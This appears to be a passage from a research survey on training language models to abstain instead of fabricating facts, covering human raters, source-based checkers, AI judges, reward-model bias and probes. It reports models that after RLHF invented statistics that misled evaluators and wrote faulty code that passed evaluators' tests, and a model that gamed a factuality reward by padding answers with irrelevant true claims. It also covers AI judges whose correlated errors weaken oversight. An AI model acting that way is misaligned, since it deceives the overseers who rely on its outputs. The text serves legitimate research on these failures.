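The trained model's errors were harder to see, though the evaluators put in no less effort. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Both the original and trained models invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsensical. The trained model supported one wrong answer with made-up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Faulty programs from the trained model could pass every test that an evaluator wrote.

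These models had only 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the tasks required reading or reasoning rather than recalling facts, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current models or to questions about birthdays. But if raters miss some kinds of error more than others, training on their approval favours those kinds, whatever the model's size or the task.

### Specialists and the cost of checking

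Expertise alone doesn't solve the problem. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long research reports that AI systems had compiled from many sources. Each specialist worked in a field where they had published peer-reviewed research as first author. They proposed their own research questions and chose the reports they felt most confident about.

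Some of the claims were hidden tests whose status the researchers already knew. About one in five of these was true and well supported. The rest contained planted errors, such as a misattributed citation or a reversal of cause and effect. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

Without assistance, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, whereas rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%. If the score depends only on whether a specialist called a claim supported or unsupported, they must have caught between 51% and 76% of the planted errors, depending on how many true claims they judged correctly. The bottom of that range is barely above the 47% break-even point. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9% as they audited the verdicts of three successively stronger AI systems, although by then they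 also knew the reports better.

A claim in a research report is far harder to check than a birthday, and Huang and colleagues note that checking a single one can take hours. The result means that a developer can't treat an expert's verdict as correct merely because the expert knows the field, though it doesn't mean that specialists would miss half of all invented dates.

Simpler claims cost less to check, but checking many of them is still expensive. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) hired a professional annotation firm to check claims in AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The claims had no existing verdicts, so the annotators had to judge each one themselves. Three annotators checked each claim, taking about three minutes apiece, at a cost of about $2.50 per annotator, or $7.50 per claim. The researchers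 had already collected up to ten web pages for each claim, and the price would presumably have been higher if the annotators had needed to search for evidence.

At that price, checking 10,000 preference pairs that each set one short factual answer against "I don't know" would cost $75,000. Long answers would cost much more. Those in Niwa's study contained 11.3 claims on average, so checking both responses in such a pair would cost about $170, or $1.7 million for 10,000 pairs. Using one annotator instead of three would cut these figures by two thirds. Specialists take longer. Huang's team needed more than 400 hours for 944 claims, including the later audits, or over 25 minutes per claim.

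### Ways to get better ratings

Hosking and colleagues recommend that developers use trained, well-paid raters or carefully combine ratings from several people per response, but they tested neither. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's raters to skip comparisons they lacked the expertise to judge. To save money, it had only one person label most comparisons, even though its raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

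Adding raters can backfire if the developer takes a majority vote. Suppose three people each have an independent 35% chance of spotting a fabrication, close to the rate for Wen's readers after RLHF. A majority will spot it only 28% of the time, but at least one of them will spot it 73% of the time. It therefore makes more sense to let one rater with evidence overrule two who noticed nothing. Niwa and colleagues similarly gave a verdict backed by evidence precedence over "not enough information", and used a majority vote only when annotators reached opposite verdicts.

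The requirement for evidence matters because raters also see errors that aren't there. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in short AI-written descriptions of hotels, with the source text alongside. Only 24% of the workers passed the two attention checks, one of which praised a Dubai hotel's views across the Hudson River, even though the researchers had run three pilot studies and offered a bonus for passing. When experts at the company reviewed 60 of the marked passages, they found no error in 32 of them. The researchers suspect that workers marked information as false when they couldn't quickly find it in the text. If any one of three raters could reject an answer without giving evidence, and each wrongly rejected 20% of true answers, the group would reject almost half of the true answers.

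More time should help raters when the answer is easy to look up, such as a birthday. There is little direct evidence for this, because Wen's team did not vary the time limits. One of their results suggests that more time alone is not enough. Their first QuALITY reward was based on evaluations by people who had no time limit and were told to do their best, yet training on that reward increased the approval of wrong answers about as much as training on Chatbot Arena did.

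Another option is to let raters say that they can't verify an answer. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), which collected conversations and ratings from volunteers, told raters to research whether a reply was accurate and to skip the rating if they couldn't tell. Survey research gives some reason to expect this to help. In *Position* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out that people often answer survey questions without holding a real opinion, and that the pattern of answers changes dramatically when "I don't know" is available. But their own analysis of preference data concerns judgements of harm and doesn't test whether the option makes factual ratings more accurate.

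Raters would probably use the option often. In Niwa's study, 29.2% of claims ended up as "not enough information", even though nearly all of them came with web pages to inspect. But a developer who discards unverifiable pairs loses many of the examples that could teach abstention, because the obscure facts that raters struggle to verify are also the ones that models tend to fabricate. Marking every unverifiable answer as worse than "I don't know" would keep those examples, but it would also teach the model to withhold true answers that raters couldn't confirm. The better use of the option is to send such answers to someone with more time or better sources.

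A single preference rating mixes truth with helpfulness, and each rater decides how much weight to give truth. If raters label truth separately, a developer can set the penalty for an error directly, for example at 3 points, however useful the answer looked. The human evaluation in *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rated truth and informativeness separately, so "I have no comment" could count as truthful but uninformative. Evaluators did not know which model had written an answer. To rate its truth, they chose one of 13 descriptions, such as "mostly true", which the researchers had matched to truth scores in advance, and they consulted a reliable source where appropriate.

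A separate truth label can still be wrong. In Hosking's study, crowdworkers marked factual errors separately from overall quality, but assertive wording still misled them. Separate labels give truth the right weight once someone has established it, but they don't help a rater who doesn't notice that a date such as 3 July is false. Wen's team also trained models on correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

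## Using reference sources to decide what is true

Developers can check responses against a source to rely less on what raters know. The source can be a stored answer, a passage quoted beside the response, or web pages that a program finds and reads.

### Questions with stored answers

The simplest source is a set of questions with established answers. A grader compares each response with the stored answer and marks it correct, incorrect, or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A developer can score these labels 1, $-L$, and 0, respectively, or turn them into preference pairs.

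The simplest grader is a program that checks whether the response and the stored answer are the same string. Suppose the question is when the mathematician Ada Lovelace was born, and the stored answer is "10 December 1815". Exact matching rejects "December 10th, 1815", which is right. It also counts "I'm not sure" as an error if the program recognises only "I don't know", which penalises an honest response for its wording. A program that accepts any response containing the stored answer is too lenient, because it gives full marks to "3 July or 10 December 1815".

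Exact matching is safer when the answer has a fixed form. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used it for GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which the model had to pick an option or write "I don't know". For PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the paper used GPT-4.1 to label each answer correct, incorrect or abstaining. Grading is much easier for an AI model that is given the right answer than for one working without a source.

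Most questions that users ask have no stored answer. *SAGE* (2025) describes a short-answer grader that searches the web, summarises what it finds and refines its search before giving a verdict. This takes more work than a single search but is more reliable when the answer is ambiguous.

### Showing raters the evidence

In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind built three systems that showed raters evidence for each answer.

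OpenAI's WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web through a text-only browser and copied out passages as references. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had raters judge whether each claim was common knowledge or was supported by a reliable reference. They did not require raters to research whether an answer was true, which would have been difficult and subjective. When choosing the better answer overall, raters considered first whether an answer contained unsupported information, then whether it answered the question.

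That order should favour "I don't know" over an unsupported date, but WebGPT almost always tried to answer, sometimes from very unreliable pages. It once asserted that the power of thought can make a wish come true. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3 with one of its prompts replied "I have no comment" to 49% of questions. WebGPT was still more truthful than GPT-3 overall, with 75% of its answers true.

Nakano and colleagues expected references to make raters more consistent. Their raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's raters did, though the tasks were different. Each comparison took about ten minutes.

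DeepMind's GopherCite could quote only text that appeared word for word in a page found with Google Search. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the answer was true. They trained a reward model on about 33,000 comparisons and used it to choose the best of up to 64 sampled answers. If the best answer scored below a threshold, the system could return "I don't know" instead.

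In this table, a good answer is one that raters found both plausible and supported. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, assuming the results at 70% coverage are exactly 90% and 80%.

| Questions | Good answers when attempting all | Good answers when attempting 70% | Good answers lost and bad answers avoided, per 100 questions | Penalty $L$ above which declining pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
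| Natural Questions (short factual queries) | 80% | 90% | 17 and 13 | 1.3 |
| ELI5 (requests for explanations) | 67% | 80% | 11 and 19 | 0.6 |

On Natural Questions, declining withheld more good answers than bad ones. It was worthwhile only if a bad answer did at least about 1.3 times as much harm as a good answer did good. GopherCite had learned to always answer, and abstentions depended only on the reward model's score, so the developer could change the score threshold without retraining.

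Later in 2022, DeepMind applied the method to conversation with Sparrow. Raters saw the search result next to each reply and judged 78% of Sparrow's evidence-backed factual replies both plausible and supported. But Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, warn that such replies are "not necessarily factually correct". Some of the researchers therefore checked 100 other Sparrow conversations against outside sources. Excluding answers they were unsure about, they rated about 80% true or mostly true.

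### Supported but false

When Menick's team tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, some of its answers were supported by their quotations but were not true. Raters found 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible. When raters judged the same answers without the quotations, but with the test's lists of correct and incorrect answers, only 22.2% were both truthful and informative. GopherCite's answer to a question about what drinking Red Bull gives you was "wings", with a quotation of the company's slogan. Another answer was that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, with a quotation from a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers were not literally true.

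GopherCite was also less truthful than the original Gopher model. Gopher's answers were truthful 31.0% of the time and both truthful and informative 21.2% of the time, compared with 22.4% and 22.2% for GopherCite. The share of answers that were both true and informative barely changed, but true answers that gave no information almost disappeared, and false answers rose from 69% to about 78%. A system that must always answer and always quote something can't say that it doesn't know the answer.

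Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a model to quote sources can favour the false answer. If no page says that Red Bull can't make you grow wings, the model has nothing to quote for the truth, but it can quote the widely repeated slogan. GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because an article had debunked the myth that they use only 10%.

A genuine quotation can also mislead, for example if a model cites one study and leaves out several that failed to replicate it. Nakano and colleagues concede that their procedure rewards models for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't reflect the evidence fairly. Both teams suggest having another model look for evidence against each claim.

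Raters who judge overall helpfulness may not notice poor sourcing. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, audited four AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Responses that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96, though four engines are a small sample. If developers built preference pairs from those helpfulness ratings, they might often mark the worse-sourced answer as the chosen one.

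### Checking long answers claim by claim

FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced for biographies, splits an answer into short claims with one piece of information each and checks every claim against Wikipedia. The score is the answer's precision:

$$P = \frac{\text{claims that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

A short biography might read, "Ada Lovelace was an English mathematician who worked with Charles Babbage. She was born in London on 3 July 1815 and died in 1852." A program could split and label it like this.

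| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace was English. | Supported |
| Ada Lovelace was a mathematician. | Supported |
| Ada Lovelace worked with Charles Babbage. | Supported |
| Ada Lovelace was born in London. | Supported |
| Ada Lovelace was born on 3 July 1815. | Not supported (it was 10 December) |
| Ada Lovelace died in 1852. | Supported |

The precision is 5/6, or 83%. If the program had treated the year and the day of her birth as separate claims, the same text would have scored 6/7, or 86%. If the model had left out the date, the precision would have been 100%, but a biography saying only that Lovelace was English would also have scored 100%.

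FActScore leaves out answers that abstain completely, so it can't compare "I don't know" with a fabricated biography. Admitting ignorance within an answer can also lower the score. One biography from the search engine Perplexity included a statement that little information was available about the writer Zamfir Arbore, and the annotators marked this as an unsupported fact.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. A language model splits the text into claims and rewrites each one to stand alone, so that "She was born in London" becomes "Ada Lovelace was born in London". It drops claims it considers irrelevant to the question, runs five searches for each remaining claim by default, and then gives a verdict.

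Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE extracted claims not worth checking, such as "3.2 is a number", and that its relevance check removed some that were. Their own method, VeriScore, extracts only claims about events or states that a source could confirm. It also gives credit for completeness. If an answer has $n$ claims, of which $S$ have support, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

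where $K$ is the number of supported claims needed for full marks on completeness. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in models' answers to similar prompts.

This formula contains a threshold that nobody chose. If $K$ is 6, the Lovelace biography scores 0.83 with the false date, 0.91 with no date and 1 with the right one. Adding a date therefore raises the expected score if it has more than a 45% chance of being right. In general, as long as an answer has fewer than $K$ supported claims, another claim is worth adding when its probability exceeds

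$$\frac{S}{n+K}$$

which is half the answer's current score. A good answer scoring 0.9 should include only claims that are at least 45% likely to be true, but a poor one scoring 0.2 gains from anything above 10%. A complete "I don't know" scores 0, the same as an answer in which every claim is false. Used as a reward, the score therefore encourages a model to guess most when it knows least. Researchers still use it: *Only Say What You Know* (2026) adopts it as its main measure, with GPT-5 doing the checking.

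### How accurate the automatic checkers are

Song and colleagues point out that SAFE's creators had tested it only on FActScore's biographies. Zhao's team also used biographies, but had three people with full internet access check 786 claims. The team took the majority verdict as correct and compared it with the verdicts of FActScore, SAFE and their own method, BAFE. BAFE first checks each claim against a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only if the page doesn't support the claim.

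| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

At these prices, checking both answers in 10,000 preference pairs would cost about $1,300 with BAFE and $9,900 with SAFE. Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography for human annotation, which would come to $80,000 for the same 20,000 answers. SAFE searched more than BAFE but was no more accurate, apparently because many results were duplicates and short search snippets lacked context.

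Min and colleagues reported an error rate below 2% for their automatic version of FActScore. That figure is for a model's average score, in which mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out, and their annotators checked claims only against Wikipedia. These differences may explain why it seems to conflict with the 70% agreement on individual claims. Labeling a preference pair requires the right verdict on two particular answers, so the claim-by-claim figure matters more.

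Some of the disagreement is unavoidable because people don't always agree on what a document supports. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found that 9.1% were ambiguous and another 6.7% were mislabeled. It is ambiguous, for instance, whether a document that gives a figure of 1000.3 supports a claim of 1000.

Finding the right passage is also hard. Niwa and colleagues scored GPT-5.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect and each of the three possible verdicts counts equally. It scored 0.55 with no source, 0.77 when given the deciding passage, and 0.70 when it had to find that passage among up to ten pages. All six models they tested were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on side details. Errors in the direct answer usually matter most when a developer is deciding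 whether the model should have abstained.

### One contradiction scores zero

Chen and colleagues replaced the percentage with a yes-or-no test, which they call binary retrieval-augmented reward. A verifier model reads the prompt, the whole response and passages retrieved from the web. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the verifier finds any contradiction} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

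The Lovelace biography would score 0 because of its date, even though its other five claims are right. Without the date, it would score 1, the same as "I don't know".

The researchers took prompts from real conversations with OpenAI's models and saved up to ten web pages for each prompt. They trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each sampled answer against others to the same prompt. These results are for the larger model, Qwen3-8B. The abstention rates before training are calculated from the other figures.

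| Measure | PopQA, before and after | GPQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 71.2% and 26.8% | 50.0% and 28.3% |
| Abstentions | about 8% and 55.2% | about 1% and 27.5% |
| Accuracy when the model chose to answer | 22.3% and 40.2% | 49.4% and 60.9% |
| Accuracy when it had to answer | 20.2% and 20.6% | 48.2% and 48.8% |

The model abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. On PopQA, correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18% of all questions, while wrong answers fell by 44 percentage points. The last row shows that the model had not forgotten the facts. But it should have abstained much more often, since about six in ten of the PopQA answers it attempted were still wrong.

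Correct answers and abstentions both score 1 and wrong answers score 0, so a model that maximised only this reward would abstain unless it was 100% confident. The model kept answering because the KL penalty held it close to its original behaviour and because training ended early. The researchers stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. When they made the KL penalty too weak, the model gave very short, uninformative responses. A developer who wanted the model to answer only when it was at least 75% confident could instead set the reward for abstaining to 0.75, though the verifier would have to recognise abstentions.

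Chen and colleagues also trained the same model with VeriScore as the reward. This reduced wrong answers on PopQA to 43.6%, a smaller reduction than with the binary reward, and made the model worse at ordinary requests. Its score on AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares responses, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 after training with the binary reward. The model had learned to earn reward by adding true claims that were irrelevant or too general to be useful. For example, it could add to a biography of Lovelace that London is in England. The binary reward gives nothing for extra true claims. It reduced the number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only from 8.8 to 8.6.

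Reading the whole response at once makes the binary check two to four times as fast as VeriScore, but it may also make the verifier more lenient. In Niwa's study, four small open models became much less accurate when they were given the question and the full answer along with a claim. The share of claims that one model labeled as supported rose from 54% to 93%. Chen's verifier was a larger model with a different task, so it may not have had this problem.

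### When the sources fail

A search often neither confirms nor refutes a claim. When Song's annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they found support for 176, a contradiction for only 9, and inconclusive evidence for the other 135. For 128 of the inconclusive claims, the results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim, and for the other 7, the results conflicted with one another. VeriScore counts all 135 as unsupported, so only about 6% of the claims it would penalise in that sample were clearly contradicted by the evidence. The binary reward would not penalise the 128, but it could give the other 7 a zero because some of the evidence contradicted them.

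If nobody has published a person's birthday, VeriScore penalises the true date as much as an invented one. The binary reward gives the true date, an invented date and "I don't know" 1 point each, so it does not discourage inventing one. Chen's team dropped prompts for which they found fewer than three documents. That makes the reward more reliable, but it removes many obscure topics, where fabrication is worst. In Min's study, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known.

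When a source doesn't mention something, that is sometimes good evidence that it isn't true. Min's annotators rejected a claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, because her Wikipedia page didn't mention the film and the film's page didn't mention her. They also rejected a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity, because his page didn't mention it. The second inference is much weaker, since Wikipedia lists film roles far more thoroughly than donations. A checker can also look at the wrong page. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly named the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore marked the claim as unsupported because the director's name was on the film's page and not on Flaherty's.

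Sources can be wrong too. One Wikipedia article stated that the film *Kick* had won its director several awards for a debut, but its own table listed only one. Niwa and colleagues accepted evidence only from 1,397 vetted web domains. This keeps out anonymous posts, but Menick and colleagues object that no list of trusted sources would cover every claim of interest, and that even good sources contain errors.

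Other sources were once right but are now out of date. In Niwa's study, the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time, so the researchers attached a date to every label. In one of its WebGPT evaluations, OpenAI had raters accept any answer that had been accurate within the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden all counted as the current US president. This rule is fair to a model with old training data, but using it to label training data would reward answers that are years out of date.

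Finally, some true claims appear in no document. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Anyone can work this out by checking the presidents' occupations, but a search for a sentence stating it may find nothing. A checker that looks only for a supporting passage would treat this claim the same as an invented birthday.

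## Using AI judges to decide what is true

When no document settles a claim, a developer can still ask a language model whether it is true, which costs much less than asking a human rater. An AI judge will often give a verdict even on a birthday that nobody has published. The judge can be a language model working from memory or a reward model trained on human comparisons. The model that wrote the answer also gives clues about whether the answer is right. Finally, a person can make the decision with help from AI.

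### Judging from memory

Judges without sources make many mistakes. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on about 20,000 Chinese news claims, roughly half of them false. GPT-4o did best, averaging 76.2% across four prompting methods, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had already examined. GPT-4o was again the most accurate, at 73.3%, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims. The accuracy figure must exclude those claims, so GPT-4o judged only about 42% of all claims correctly. All five models misjudged factual statements more often than opinions.

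Judges can also fabricate. In an example from Guo's team, a model considered a rumour that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. It replied that the story was true and cited a police report and confirmation from the local government. The police had found no such case. Invented facts were the most common flaw in the models' explanations, accounting for 1,703 of the 4,891 flawed ones.

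The newest models in these tests date from early 2025, and current ones probably do better. In both tests, the models judged single claims rather than pairs of answers. That suits this purpose because "I don't know" contains no claim about the world, so a judge comparing it with "3 July" only has to decide whether 3 July is right.

Average accuracy overstates how useful a judge is, because the judge and the model in training learn from much the same text and tend to fail on the same questions. Both may repeat a misconception that is common in that text. If a person's birthday is missing from it, the judge can only assess whether a date the model makes up looks plausible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same one. As a result, judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from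 the same provider.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If both models accept the same share $p$, it follows that the judge catches a fraction

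$$(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

of the false claims that the other model accepts. Suppose each accepts 30% of false claims. The judge would catch 70% of the other model's errors if their mistakes were independent, but only 52.5% if the correlation were 0.25. That is barely above the 47% break-even point for a rater who nearly always prefers an answer that looks true to an abstention.

A correlation of 0.25 is realistic, since Gorbett and colleagues measured that figure for the written verdicts of 15 open-weight models. Pairs of these models jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims. The models judged fixed claims, but the researchers expect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing.

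Choosing a judge from a different model family did little to reduce shared errors when Gorbett's team tested it using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written verdict. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, so a developer has more to gain from an accurate judge than from one in a different family.

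Using better models or more judges helps less than one might expect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which a panel of nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

A developer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Suppose the developer asks two judges separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A judge that accepts both statements must be wrong about one. If both judges do this on 6 of 100 such pairs, they share an error on at least 6% of them. But the check misses a shared error when both judges accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

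An AI judge that has a reference answer may still rely on what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with ones that contradicted what the judges had learned, and the judges often failed to follow the replacements.

### Reward models that penalise doubt

A reward model is also a judge, but it is trained on people's choices and may reproduce their dislike of hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a leading benchmark. They took right and wrong answers from four sets of questions and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some.

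All five models generally preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, contrary to OpenAI's ranking. The only exception was AllenAI's model on the PlausibleQA question set, where it preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

Hedging a right answer also made the models less likely to choose it over a direct wrong one, lowering their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the benchmark, chose the hedged right answer only 26.5% of the time.

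This table shows results before and after a correction that Fein's team devised. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A negative loss means that hedging helped the right answer.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer on MMLU, before and after | Average accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged, before and after (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 37.6% and 48.9% | 9.4 and −3.6 |
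| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% and 82.9% | 30.6 and −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% and 69.7% | 23.1 and 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% and 80.4% | 22.6 and 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% and 47.1% | 27.1 and 0.8 |

The correction works on the list of numbers, $h$, that a reward model computes from a text just before it assigns a score. The researchers took identical answers with and without the hedge, averaged $h$ for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction $v$ that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from every new text before scoring it:

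$$h' = h - \alpha\,(v^\top h)\,v$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the entire component along that direction. The correction needed no retraining, and average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. Afterwards the models mostly scored direct answers higher on questions they had judged correctly and hedged answers higher on those they had got wrong, so the bias had apparently been masking some useful information in the models.

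Removing a direction can also remove information. Fein's team applied the same method to statements of low, medium or high confidence. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation between the confidence level it preferred and the correctness of its judgements rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13, although a half-strength correction left it intact. The team didn't train a language model with the corrected scores, and they tested hedged answers rather than "I don't know".

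Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias two years earlier. When they attached different confidence scores to identical responses, reward models preferred the version with the higher score, whether the response was good or bad. Models also gave themselves high confidence scores more often after RLHF than before.

The first of Leng's two remedies further trains the reward model to score a chosen response higher when it comes with high confidence, and a rejected response higher when it comes with low confidence. On a school mathematics test, this reduced one language model's calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, by 6.44 points compared with ordinary training.

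The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. The adjustments reverse for an answer one point below average.

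The first remedy relies on which response people chose, and the second on whether the reward model gave an above-average score, so neither uses labels for truth. If the reward model scores "3 July" above average, the second remedy gives the language model extra reward for stating that date with confidence.

A reward model that can't tell true answers from false ones can score them only by how they sound. It gives both kinds the same average score, $r$, and compares that with the score of an abstention, $r_a$. The earlier formula for a model's odds $O$ of answering then becomes

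$$\ln O = \ln O_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r-r_a}{\beta}$$

The model's chance of being right, $p$, no longer appears, so training makes the model more or less willing to answer every question by the same factor. It cannot teach the model to answer when it knows and abstain when it doesn't.

Real reward models can detect some errors. On short solutions to school mathematics problems, the four newer models in Fein's study chose the correct one 75% to 85% of the time. But lengthening the correct solution reduced this rate from 81% to 56% for AllenAI's model. On questions that the five reward models otherwise judged correctly, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, and removing a single direction did not fix this.

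### Signals from the model itself

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which suggests that the dates were guesses. A developer can sample several answers to the same question and use how much they agree as a signal of correctness.

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, had a model answer each question ten times and label each answer "sure" or "unsure". A second, smaller model grouped answers with the same meaning. They rewarded the first model for labeling an answer "sure" when its group contained at least five answers, and "unsure" when it contained fewer. They counted "unsure" as an abstention.

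On three question sets unlike the training data, this method balanced correct answers and justified abstentions better than the alternatives tested. Some simpler methods did better on the training data itself.

Semantic entropy condenses the same groups into a single number for each question. If $f_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, a simple version is

$$H = -\sum_k f_k \ln f_k$$

Three different birthdays in three attempts give an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three answers. If nine of ten answers agree, the entropy is 0.33. If all ten agree, it is zero, even if the date they give is wrong.

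In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by testing several ways of detecting errors. They called an error self-consistent if a model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all gave the same answer. The figures below are AUROC scores, the probability that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance.

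| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Probe on the model that answered | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

Semantic entropy can do worse than chance at telling self-consistent errors from right answers, because these errors barely vary between samples, while some right answers vary a little. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples but about as many self-consistent ones, so self-consistent errors will probably make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

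Training on agreement could add to them, because a model can raise its agreement by giving the same wrong answer every time and saying that it is sure. An and Xu anticipated this and added a separate reward for matching a known correct answer, so their method still needs a correctness signal from outside the model.

Tan's results suggest that a second model can help. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This can be consistent with Gorbett's finding that models often accept the same false claims, because accepting a false claim is easier than producing it. A judge that would never produce "3 July" may still accept it. In Gorbett's study, probes reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate than written verdicts, and their errors were at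 least as correlated.

Probes can also supply the reward in training. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested this on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Gemma wrote long factual answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and marked which claims were false. The researchers trained probes to predict those verdicts from Gemma's internal activity.

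When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, retract it or correct it. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and their scores were part of the reward. A good retraction named the doubtful claim and admitted uncertainty, which amounted to saying "I don't know" about a single fact. During training, the scoring probes ran on a frozen copy of Gemma, which made it harder for the model to earn rewards by disguising its internal activity.

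The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma, but the trained model alone accounted for only 10 of those percentage points. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the answer was still being written, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The corrections themselves accounted for the other 13. The full system also generated 32 candidate corrections at a time and used the probes to pick the best. The trained model alone still made about 63 claims per answer, the same as before training, so its improvement didn't come from making fewer claims.

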